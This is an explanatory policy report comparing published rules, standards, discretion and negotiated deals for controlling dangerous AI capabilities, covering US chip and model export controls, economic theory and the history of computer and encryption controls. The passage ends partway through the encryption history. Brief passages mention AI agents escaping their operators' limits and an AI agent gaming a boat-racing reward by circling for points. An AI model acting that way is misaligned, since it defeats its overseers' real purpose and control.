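# Rules versus Case-by-Case Deals in Governing Dangerous AI Capabilities

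## What is the difference between governing by rule and governing by deal?

Governments have two main ways to control a dangerous technology. They can publish a rule that applies to everyone, such as a limit on the power of the computer chips that companies may export, or they can let officials decide case by case, often by bargaining with the company or country that wants permission. The United States has used both on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2022, at first for the chips that AI developers need and in 2026 for AI models themselves. Arguments over which works better go wrong when people assume that rules are strict and discretion is lenient.

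A *rule* is a published requirement whose content officials fix before a case arises, such as "no chips above this score to these countries". A good rule is legible, meaning outsiders can read it, apply it to their own case and check whether others comply. A *standard* is also public, but more general. A ban on exports that pose an "unacceptable risk" leaves most cases open until someone decides which risks are unacceptable. *Discretion* is an official's power to choose among outcomes when no published test determines the choice. A *deal* is treatment specific to one firm or country that the parties negotiate, often in exchange for something.

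It is tempting to line these up on one scale from rigid to flexible. But they differ on two separate questions.

| | Does the content exist before the case? | Is it the same for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Yes | Yes, for everyone in the same position |
| Standard | Only the wording | The wording is; the results may vary |
| Discretion | No | Nothing guarantees it |
| Deal | Not before the bargain, often precisely after it | No |

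A signed deal can be more exact than any regulation, specifying even the number of units and the fee, but a competitor cannot rely on its terms. Under a standard, every company faces the same wording, though none can be sure what it will mean in its own case.

*Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2016) uses the contrast to explain why firms in sub-Saharan Africa complain of policy uncertainty even where the written policy doesn't change. In an ideal "rules" world, the facts of a case and the published policy together determine what officials do. In a "deals" world, officials' actions also depend on who the firm is and what it offers. In Kenya, for example, customs collected an average of 20 percent on 435 kinds of imported goods with an official tariff of 40 percent, and nothing on at least a quarter of them, largely because of exemptions for particular purposes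 and importers.

They define a deal as firm-specific treatment that departs from what perfect enforcement would have produced. That definition fits tariffs better than export licensing, where the regulations often let officials decide, so there is no single correct outcome to depart from. "Deal" therefore has to cover lawful bargains as well as departures from the rules. Their distinction between open deals, which any firm can get, and closed deals, which only certain firms can get, still applies.

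### What a government can act on

The AI capabilities at issue include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Governments also worry about loss of control, in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) act outside the limits their operators set. The main US agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a November 2026 BIS rule, lists dangers that include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "targeted cyber-disruption". Those dangers involve people using AI to do harm, while loss of control can happen without an ill-intentioned user.

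Customs officers cannot inspect a capability, so a government has to act on something a company makes, rents out or publishes. Chips are the most tangible candidate because they are physical goods that can be counted.

A company that cannot import chips may still rent them over the internet from a data centre in a third country, so rented computing power is another point of control. BIS (2026) said it issued the November rule because companies could get around the existing restrictions this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That equals 800 hypothetical chips scoring 15,000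 each.

The model itself offers three more points of control. The first is its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, placed some weights under export control, but BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. The second is remote access, since most users only send prompts and receive answers without ever holding the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that existing regulations treat such access as an export at all. The question became urgent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. The third is public release. Control has to come before a developer publishes the weights,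 because afterward anyone can copy them and the regulations exempt widely disseminated software.

It is easy to write a fixed number into a rule for chips and computing power. For a model, its capabilities are what matter, and they are harder to put in a regulation. The AI Diffusion Rule's text was still in *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, in June 2026. It exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, according to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". This set a threshold, a number above which a rule applies, without stating the number in the text.

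### The export-control machinery, step by step

US export controls include nearly every instrument between a pure rule and a pure deal, and a company encounters them in roughly the following order.

The Commerce Department's export controls start with the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists five types of facts that determine an exporter's duties, starting with what the item is and where it is going. Exporters may classify their own products or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which must give them an official answer. At this step, officials have discretion only over what goes on the list. With the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, Commerce can also list an emerging technology provisionally, in an entry that lapses after a year unless officials extend or replace it.

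Many entries contain a threshold. For example, certain thermal cameras that record more than 60 frames a second need a licence for every destination except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Officials have almost nothing to decide in such cases, because anyone with the product's specifications can work out whether it needs a licence. Chips have similar thresholds.

The item and its destination usually determine whether an exporter is legally required to get a licence before exporting. BIS says a relatively small share of exports need a licence application. The licence requirement is a rule, but officials can expand it. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which advanced chips need a licence, and it lets the Secretary of Commerce designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national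 security adviser.

Whether an applicant is likely to get the licence depends on the review policy, which states how officials are inclined to judge applications. Officials expect to approve applications under a presumption of approval and refuse them under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review commits them to neither. The policy can vary with the buyer. In the June 2026 text, high-bandwidth memory (fast memory for AI chips) bound for China gets a presumption of approval if the receiving company has its headquarters and ultimate parent outside China and the other embargoed countries, and a presumption of denial otherwise. Some policies also set a standard for the decision. For some industrial goods going to Pakistan, officials must refuse if they find an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will reach a forbidden use or user.

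Companies respond even when a regulator only announces how it is inclined to decide. In January 2026, BIS moved certain AI chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) predicted about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect to be refused.

BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* describes the review that follows, which has fixed deadlines but no predetermined result. Other departments, mainly Defense, Energy and State, then have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, which can determine whether transactions worth billions of dollars succeed or fail, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's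 Operating Committee*. A dissenting department can appeal to two higher bodies and finally to the President. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but this period can be paused while BIS and the applicant negotiate.

BIS also negotiates with licence applicants, so a bargain over one firm's terms can be part of the ordinary procedure. When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must write to the applicant, state which changes (if any) would make it reconsider, and name a person to talk to. The applicant has 20 days to respond. A licence for goods caps their quantity and value, generally lasts four years, and may carry conditions that apply to nobody else. BIS can revoke it without notice.

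A general licence is a published permission that anyone who meets its conditions may use without applying, so officials exercise their judgement once, when they write it. Because the text is public, outsiders can also spot mistakes in it. BIS widened one such licence in December 2024 to cover high-bandwidth memory, and Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) pointed out that the text appeared to lift the wrong requirement, one that did not apply to the memory. The Validated End-User programme is a hybrid of rule and deal. BIS approves companies by name, and those companies can then receive specified items without a separate licence for each sale (Holland & Knight, 2024).

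The "is informed" letter is the furthest from governing by rule, because BIS uses it to impose a licence requirement on a named company without first making a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government does not publish these letters and that they often precede broader restrictions. Chip companies received them in 2022, shortly before the general chip rule of October that year. An "is informed" letter creates a legal duty, whereas Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes BIS's other warning letters as closer to suggestions, although ignoring one can count against a company later. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that the items in "is informed"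 letters are not on the control list and that treatment is unequal. The power does not have to be used company by company, since a 2001 text of the regulations allowed BXA, as BIS was then called, to inform exporters either "individually by specific notice" or by amending the regulations for all.

### One sale under four regimes

Suppose a US firm wants to sell 10,000 advanced chips to a data-centre company abroad.

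Under a pure rule, exporting a chip is illegal if its performance score is at or above a published threshold and the destination is on a published list of countries. All other exports are allowed. To determine whether a sale is legal, the firm needs the chip's score, which its engineers have, and the destination, which is in the contract. It can do this in an afternoon without speaking to an official, and a rival can check the answer.

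Suppose a standard replaced the rule and prohibited any sale that poses an unacceptable risk of diversion to a hostile military. The firm would know that it has to show the risk is acceptable, but it would have to investigate who owns the customer, who rents the customer's machines and whether earlier shipments have gone missing. The customer can answer some of these questions, and banks or investigators may be able to answer the rest. The firm would also have to judge how much risk officials will accept, by studying past decisions or asking specialist lawyers or BIS itself.

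Under pure discretion, a firm cannot know in advance what will decide its case. If the law provides only that the Secretary may permit or forbid a sale, the firm cannot tell whether the customer's record matters more than, say, this month's trade talks. Only the official can tell it, and the official may not have decided yet. A rival's approval last month is weak evidence that the firm will get approval too.

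In a deal, the firm must find out what the government wants in return, who has authority to promise it, and whether a successor will honour the promise. The firm might get permission for exactly 10,000 chips over two years in return for a share of the revenue. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced a similar deal in December 2025, under which the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The January 2026 change in review policy then put part of this bargain into published text.

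### Strictness and mixture

None of the four is inherently strict or lenient. A rule can permit everything, and the November 2026 rule exempts data centres' work on commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. A deal can be so expensive that the firm rejects it. The January 2026 change shows that strictness and predictability can change separately. BIS loosened its policy on chips for China but made the outcome harder to predict, because companies had at least known what to expect under a presumption of denial.

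That January policy also shows how thoroughly real regimes mix rules with case-by-case decisions. To export the 10,000 chips to China under the policy, the firm would first have to show that they fell below two published performance limits. Exports of that chip model to China could not exceed half of its US sales, so if the firm had exported none there before, it would need to have already shipped at least 20,000 to American customers. An independent US laboratory would have to test at least a sample of each shipment, and BIS could disqualify the laboratory "at any time and for any reason". Even if the firm met all these conditions, officials would still decide case by case whether to allow the export.

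Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that it operates as one. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. The rule had incorporated an older licence requirement for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, and exporters were unsure whether that requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS had to issue guidance confirming that it did.

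### The five criteria

This report compares the instruments on five criteria. Predictability is how well companies and allied governments can know in advance what they may do. Evasion is how easily someone can obtain the capability despite a control, either by following only its letter or by breaking it undetected. Corruption risk, which includes favouritism as well as bribery, depends on how much room an instrument gives officials to reward friends and how likely anyone is to notice. Speed of adaptation is how quickly a government can change a control after the technology changes, which matters a good deal when a model can become outdated within months. Verifiability is how well outsiders, including rival states, can check that a government and its companies are doing what they promised.

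## When does theory favour fixing the rule in advance, and when deciding each case?

A rule and a standard can ban exactly the same exports, but officials settle most of a rule's meaning once, when they write it, whereas firms and officials have to work out what a standard means in each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, based an economic analysis on this difference in timing. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) was a forerunner of this approach. Rules usually cost more to write, because officials have to study the problem and settle on an answer, while standards usually cost more to apply, because a firm has to pay for advice on how the standard will be interpreted and an official has to decide later whether the firm got it right. Which is cheaper therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up.

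### Writing costs and case costs

Suppose a rule costs $100,000 of staff time to write and $1,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $20,000 to write and $5,000 to apply. (These numbers are invented.) The rule costs $80,000 more to write but saves $4,000 per case, so the two break even at 20 cases.

Now suppose the rule goes out of date after a year and officials have to rewrite it, while the standard's general wording still applies. Compare eight frontier models a year (general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best of their time) with 3,000 chip licences a year.

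| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 models, one year | 108 | 60 |
| 8 models a year for five years, if the rule lasts | 140 | 220 |
| 8 models a year for five years, new rule every year | 540 | 220 |
| 3,000 chip licences, one year | 3,100 | 15,020 |
| 3,000 chip licences a year for five years, new rule every year | 15,500 | 75,020 |

For models, the rule's short life reverses the result, because the rule would need two and a half years to pay for itself but expires after one. For chips, the rule's lifespan hardly matters, because officials could write the rule 120 times in a year and still spend less than they would under the standard.

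A standard becomes easier to apply if officials publish their decisions, because later firms can read how earlier cases were decided. As decisions accumulate, the standard turns into something close to a rule. Unpublished "is informed" letters don't help later firms in this way. Deals are the furthest from rules. They need almost no drafting in advance, but each firm has to negotiate its own from scratch.

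### The cost of wrong decisions

When the danger is a cyberattack or a biological weapon, staff time is a small consideration compared with the harm from wrong decisions. Officials can let a dangerous export through or block a harmless one, and counting the harm from both errors can change whether fixed rules or case-by-case decisions are better.

Suppose each wrong decision costs 100. Suppose also that a chip rule based only on performance and destination gets 10 percent of cases wrong, because it doesn't take account of who the customer is, while officials applying a standard get 2 percent wrong. The average case now costs 11 under the rule (1 to apply it, plus 10 for errors) and 7 under the standard. For 3,000 licences the totals are 33,100 and 21,020, and the standard is cheaper for any number of cases.

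With eight models, the standard saved 48 in the first year, but that saving disappears if officials applying it wrongly clear one model that a rule would have stopped and the damage exceeds 48. For a model that helps someone make a pathogen, the damage would be many times that. So where a single mistake could be catastrophic, the number of cases matters much less than which instrument leads to fewer such mistakes.

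It isn't obvious whether rules or standards work better. Rules go wrong when the line is crude, and standards go wrong when officials misjudge a case or firms misjudge what officials will decide. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily work out beforehand how it applies, which favours rules. He also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A rule doesn't have to be crude, since officials can write in a dozen conditions about the buyer, but each condition makes the rule harder to write and read.

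Vagueness can also help firms. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov model firms that care only about average outcomes. More legal uncertainty hurts these firms if larger departures from the law bring heavier penalties or a greater chance of enforcement, but helps them if they act only after a cautious regulator has approved. Export licensing resembles the second situation. A firm that expects a refusal under clear rules has little to lose from a vaguer test. This is consistent with BIS's expectation that it would receive more applications once it dropped its presumption of denial for some chips.

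### When the proxy and the purpose part

The 10 percent error rate above arises because lawmakers can rarely write their purpose directly into a rule. Instead they regulate a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies what they care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, takes its title from a problem in AI safety research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would come from racing well. The agent drove in tight circles collecting bonus items and never finished the course. A law is misspecified in the same sense when people can satisfy its proxy while defeating its purpose, or when it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to cover.

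The first kind of failure makes a rule underinclusive. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never legally in orbit. It could still approach the United States from directions that American early-warning radar did not cover. The two countries agreed on better wording in 1979.

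An overinclusive rule applies to cases outside its purpose. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition of an autonomous vehicle covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

Some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is worth accepting. The article borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. As technology changes, however, a tolerable mismatch grows. In 1992 Congress wrote detailed rules for digital audio tape recorders, which it expected to become common in American homes, and left recordings on computer hard drives out of the definition. Less than six years later,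 a court found that an early MP3 player fell outside the law because it copied music from a hard drive. The article predicts that limits on chip performance and on training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) will become outdated in the same way, covering some things they shouldn't and missing others they should cover.

Proxies become unreliable faster when firms optimise for them. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, report that AI companies now organise entire development pipelines around benchmarks and safety audits, and argue that this degrades the measures. They criticise the usual response, replacing the degraded test with a better one, for treating each failure as a local technical fault. In the cost model, a rule that firms try to get around lasts less time than one they merely obey, so officials must bear the cost of writing a new one more often.

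Lawmakers could skip the proxy and legislate the purpose itself. The Sherman Act, the basis of US antitrust law, roughly does this by banning restraints of trade, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts it as a success. But a law written this way is a standard, which costs more than a rule to apply to each case, and loose wording can also cover conduct that lawmakers didn't mean to ban. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, that covers sharing a password with a spouse, and prosecutors charged people for breaking a website's terms of service before the courts narrowed the law. The article also recommends stating the purpose in the text of the rule, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still tracks it, and amending quickly, though it concedes that agencies often treat required reviews as a formality.

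*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls the idea that fast technological change requires equally fast lawmaking "often wrong". The tape-recorder law supports that criticism, since Congress legislated for a product few people had bought. Waiting is harder to defend when the capability could cause mass casualties and nobody can recall a model's weights after release.

### The temptation to reconsider

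*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives a reason to bind officials to rules even if they judge every case correctly and want only what is good for society. The article was one of two that won the pair the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. The problem it describes is called time inconsistency.

Their plainest example is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. If the government could bind itself never to protect the area, or if it banned construction, nobody would build there and it would avoid the expense.

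The general argument needs only two periods. The government sets policies π₁ and π₂, firms make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. Because firms look ahead, x₁ depends on what they expect π₂ to be. A government that waits until the second period and then does its best will choose the π₂ at which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could commit itself at the start would choose the π₂ at which

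(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of the second-period policy on what firms do in the first period. By the second period firms have already acted, so a government deciding afresh has no reason to count it. The two policies are the same only if firms' early decisions don't respond to the later policy, or if changing those decisions would make no difference to society.

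Export licensing can produce the same trap in two steps. First, a chipmaker decides whether to design and stockpile a chip for a country that the government considers hostile. Then the government decides whether to allow the sale. Suppose the outcomes are worth the following to each side:

| | Government | Chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Firm never makes the chip | 0 | 0 |
| Firm makes it, government allows the sale | −1 | +3 |
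| Firm makes it, government refuses | −2 | −5 |

Before the chips are made, the government would like to announce that it will refuse the sale and have the firm believe it. But once they exist, refusing is its worst outcome, because it then faces layoffs, a warehouse of unsold chips and angry members of Congress. Its payoff is −2 if it refuses and −1 if it allows the sale, so it allows the sale. The chipmaker expects this and makes the chip. On these numbers, even a chance of approval just above five in eight is enough to make that worthwhile. The government ends up with −1, but it would have ended up with 0 if it had bound itself to refuse, because the firm would not have made the chip.

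Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules applies even when policymakers are honest and far-sighted. The case, they write, is "not that they [policymakers] are stupid or evil" but that discretion means choosing whatever is best in the current situation. Bribery and favouritism are a separate objection to discretion, with their own evidence.

The result depends on the numbers. If the government put the security harm of the sale at 3, it would refuse even with the chips already in the warehouse. The firm would know that, and discretion would do no damage. Time inconsistency is a problem for governments that dislike the harm but dislike the fuss of refusing even more.

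Firms can also expect a government to be too harsh. Kydland and Prescott's second example is patents. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less. An AI developer deciding whether to tell officials about a dangerous capability is in a similar position. The government would like to promise leniency in return for candour, but once it learns of the capability, it may prefer to restrict the model. A developer that expects this will disclose less unless a rule protects those who report.

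A published rule helps only if the government finds it hard to abandon. Kydland and Prescott suggest simple rules, "so it is obvious when a policymaker deviates from the policy", and raise the possibility that changes should take effect only after two years. That delay may be tolerable for tax rates, but for AI models it conflicts with the cost argument, because a rule that officials can't change for two years will be out of date for much of that time. But a rule that they can rewrite within a week, or simply stop enforcing as BIS did with the AI Diffusion Rule, gives firms the same reason to gamble as pure discretion does.

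### What the official knows

The argument for discretion is that officials can use information that was not available when the rule was written. A licensing official may know that a customer's last shipment vanished, or that a model failed a test last week. Economists study the choice between rules and discretion in delegation theory, which Bengt Holmström began in the 1970s. In this theory, a principal, such as a legislature, decides how much freedom to give an agent, such as a licensing official, who is better informed but has slightly different goals.

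In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) use a simple version in which the principal's loss is the square of the gap between the actual decision and the ideal one. Applied to chips, the decision might be how many to sell to a customer. The safe number is between 0 and 100,000, with every number equally likely, and only the official knows it. The legislature, as the principal, wants exactly the safe number. The official cares more about trade and would always add 10,000.

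With full discretion, the official always overshoots by 10,000. With chips counted in thousands, the loss is 10², or 100. If the legislature instead fixes a quota of 50,000 for everyone, the quota is right on average but often far off, and the average loss is 100²/12, or about 833. Discretion is much better here despite the official's bias. Letting the official choose freely up to a cap is better still.

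| Official's bias (thousands of chips) | Loss with full discretion | Loss with a fixed quota of 50 | Loss with discretion up to the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 833 | 87 (cap of 90) |
| 25 | 625 | 833 | 417 (cap of 75) |
| 40 | 1,600 | 833 | 747 (cap of 60) |
| 50 | 2,500 | 833 | 833 (cap of 50) |

The best cap falls as the bias grows. Full discretion becomes worse than the fixed quota at a bias of about 29,000 chips. At a bias of 50,000 chips, the best cap is so low that the official always chooses it, which makes it equivalent to a fixed quota.

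Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that a principal does best by letting an agent choose within a range when their preferences are sufficiently aligned. According to Kleiner, in *Optimal delegation*, economists have used this result to explain spending caps for managers, price ceilings and maximum tariffs in trade agreements. Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, finds that a greater risk of an untrustworthy agent should lead to less discretion, even though the limits also stop trustworthy agents from doing some good.

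The official's advantage in knowledge must be real, however, and developers often know more about their AI models than anyone in government. An official who has only the developer's account of a model adds little that a rule would miss. The principal must also let the official's decisions stand. Alonso and Matouschek point out in *Relational Delegation* that owners can overrule employees after delegating to them, and that employees who expect this may act strategically, which wastes their knowledge. Disputed US licensing cases can go up to the President, so licensing officials likewise have reason to consider what their superiors will accept as well as what they themselves know.

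### Which conditions favour which

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, model the temptation to reconsider and the value of private information together. In their model, a central bank knows more than the public about the state of the economy but is tempted to create surprise inflation. The best arrangement is a legal cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it. The cap should tighten as the temptation grows relative to the importance of the bank's information. If the temptation is severe and the information unimportant, the bank should have no discretion.

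Together with the cost argument, this gives a fairly usable test. Fixing the rule in advance is better when cases are numerous and alike, when a measurable proxy tracks the danger for longer than it takes to write the rule, and when firms invest early in the hope that officials will relent. Deciding each case is better when cases are few and varied, and when officials can learn something decisive about each one and share roughly the legislature's goals.

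Chip exports meet most of the conditions for a rule. There are many of them, engineers can measure a chip's performance, and a chipmaker invests long before it applies for a licence. The proxy is the weak point, because a performance score contains no information about the customer.

The choice is harder for frontier models. They are few, they change quickly, and their dangers come to light through testing, all of which favours discretion. But a developer may have spent billions of dollars before officials see the finished model, so the pressure to approve it is intense, and one wrong approval could outweigh every saving in the cost model. When the conditions conflict like this, the delegation results suggest setting a fixed outer limit and letting officials use their judgement within it, possibly with an escape clause for emergencies. How much discretion to allow within the limit depends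 on how well officials can test a model themselves and whether they can refuse a developer that has already spent the money.

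## What happened when computers, encryption and satellites were controlled?

During the 1990s the United States controlled fast computers with a published performance limit, encryption software with case-by-case licences, and satellites with presidential waivers (decisions not to apply a sanction to a particular party). By 2000 it had largely abandoned its approach to encryption and satellites, and it was raising the limit for computers about every six months.

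### Computers

Governments use high-performance computers both to forecast the weather and to simulate nuclear explosions. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the United States controlled them. The Commerce Department measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 it required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, while most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000.

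In January 1996 Commerce sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. For tier 2, which covered much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, they needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. For tier 3, which covered 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, they needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for buyers connected with military or weapons programmes. Tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing.

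Applying the double threshold took judgement, even though it looked like a rule. An engineer could calculate a machine's MTOPS, but the new policy left the exporter to decide whether the buyer was civilian. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), sometimes only the US government had the information to tell a civilian buyer from a military one. Computer licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. After the change, exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha and went back to the United States in late 1997.

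GAO also examined the basis for the thresholds. Commerce and the Defense Department had commissioned a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that machines of 7,000 would be by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence for these conclusions. Its own inquiries suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily buy anything above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers free of restrictions. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 for military buyers when their own study had concluded that anything below 4,000 was uncontrollable. Nobody had asked the Defense Department for a threat assessment. The Energy Department finished one in June 1998, two and a half years after the change, and concluded that high-performance computers could help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a testing ban came into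 force.

In November 1997, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The sale needed a licence if one of the reviewing departments objected within ten days. Commerce also had to check on the machines after delivery. The President could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

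This was a mild version of the delay that Kydland and Prescott had suggested to stop governments from abandoning their rules. In August 2000 President Clinton raised the licence threshold for tier 3 to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but because of the delay exporters had to keep reporting sales above 12,500 until February 2001. Inspections also fell behind. A Commerce official testified in January 2002 that about 700 were outstanding, some for computers that were no longer advanced enough to control.

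Meanwhile the licence threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 kept rising.

| Date of change or announcement | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (now for all buyers) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Even these increases did not keep up. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) describes how people could link ordinary computers that needed no licence into a cluster that worked as one machine. Such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the threshold was 28,000. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure because it did not account for clustering or new processor designs.

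However, a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone machines, and officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory said that running a cluster was harder than building one. The threshold could therefore still slow a weapons programme even if buyers could use clusters to get around it, and the government needed a better reason for each increase than the availability of clusters.

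In January 2002, after an industry coalition wrote to ask for a change, President George W. Bush raised the export-control threshold for computers to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). This was just enough to let firms export a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. In his report to Congress, the President predicted that such servers would be widely available early that year and named ten companies as producers. GAO auditors contacted all ten for *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign availability because industry had made its case informally. Commerce insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department argued that, whatever the shortcomings of the President's report, clustering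 (linking smaller computers together) had made effective control impossible.

Publishing a threshold therefore did not end bargaining, because companies bargained over the number. The officials who chose it depended on information from firms that would profit from a higher one. Still, a new threshold applied to every seller at the same time, unlike a licence negotiated by one firm.

Clinton had wanted to end the computer controls by January 2001, but the 1997 law kept them in place, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing its requirements. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, changed how it measured computer speed. It replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts high-precision additions and multiplications in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second). The United States adopted the new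 measure in 2006. Critics had already objected that moving to teraflops would only replace one measure of speed with another.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so the government put encryption on the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers. Until 1983, every cryptographic export needed its own licence.

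The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) compares the State Department's powers over export licences with the Commerce Department's. State had no deadline for deciding on a licence and could refuse one on grounds as general as the national interest, and courts could not review its decision. Commerce had 120 days, needed specific grounds to refuse, and had to consider whether foreign firms already sold something equivalent. The Council concluded that officials wanted licensing both to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let them see what companies were building, since every exporter had to submit its product for review.

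In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association agreed on a shortcut for moving mass-market software with 40-bit keys to Commerce's more lenient list. A key is a string of binary digits, and each extra digit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion keys, and 56 bits allow 65,536 times as many. State checked each product by sending the company some data and a random key. The product passed if the company sent back the correct encrypted result.

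This agreement was close to a rule, but the State Department had set out the detailed conditions in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment. The department also generally let US-controlled firms and banks have stronger encryption for their own use, under informal exemptions that were not in any regulation.

The 40-bit export limit weakened encryption inside the United States, where the law set no limit. Netscape sold a strong version of its web browser in a box and offered a weak one for download, and far more Americans used the download. Companies could also get around the controls legally, for example by selling a program without encryption to a foreign firm that then added it.

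Even so, the National Research Council saw reasons why the controls could slow the spread of good encryption. Free software from the internet was less convenient and had no established company behind it, and several of the foreign products the Council examined handled keys badly. One British program accepted a key one character long. The cost to American firms was unclear because estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to tens of billions, and the Council could not narrow them down.

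In December 1996 Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but exporters did not get all the protections that Commerce's other applicants had. His executive order removed the duty to consider whether similar products were available abroad, and applicants still could not challenge a refusal in court. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) also let companies export 56-bit products for two years in exchange for a promise to build or market products with key recovery, which would let officials with legal authority read encrypted messages without the user's knowledge. Each company had to submit a business plan with milestones, and the bureau would renew its permission every six months only if the company was keeping to the plan.

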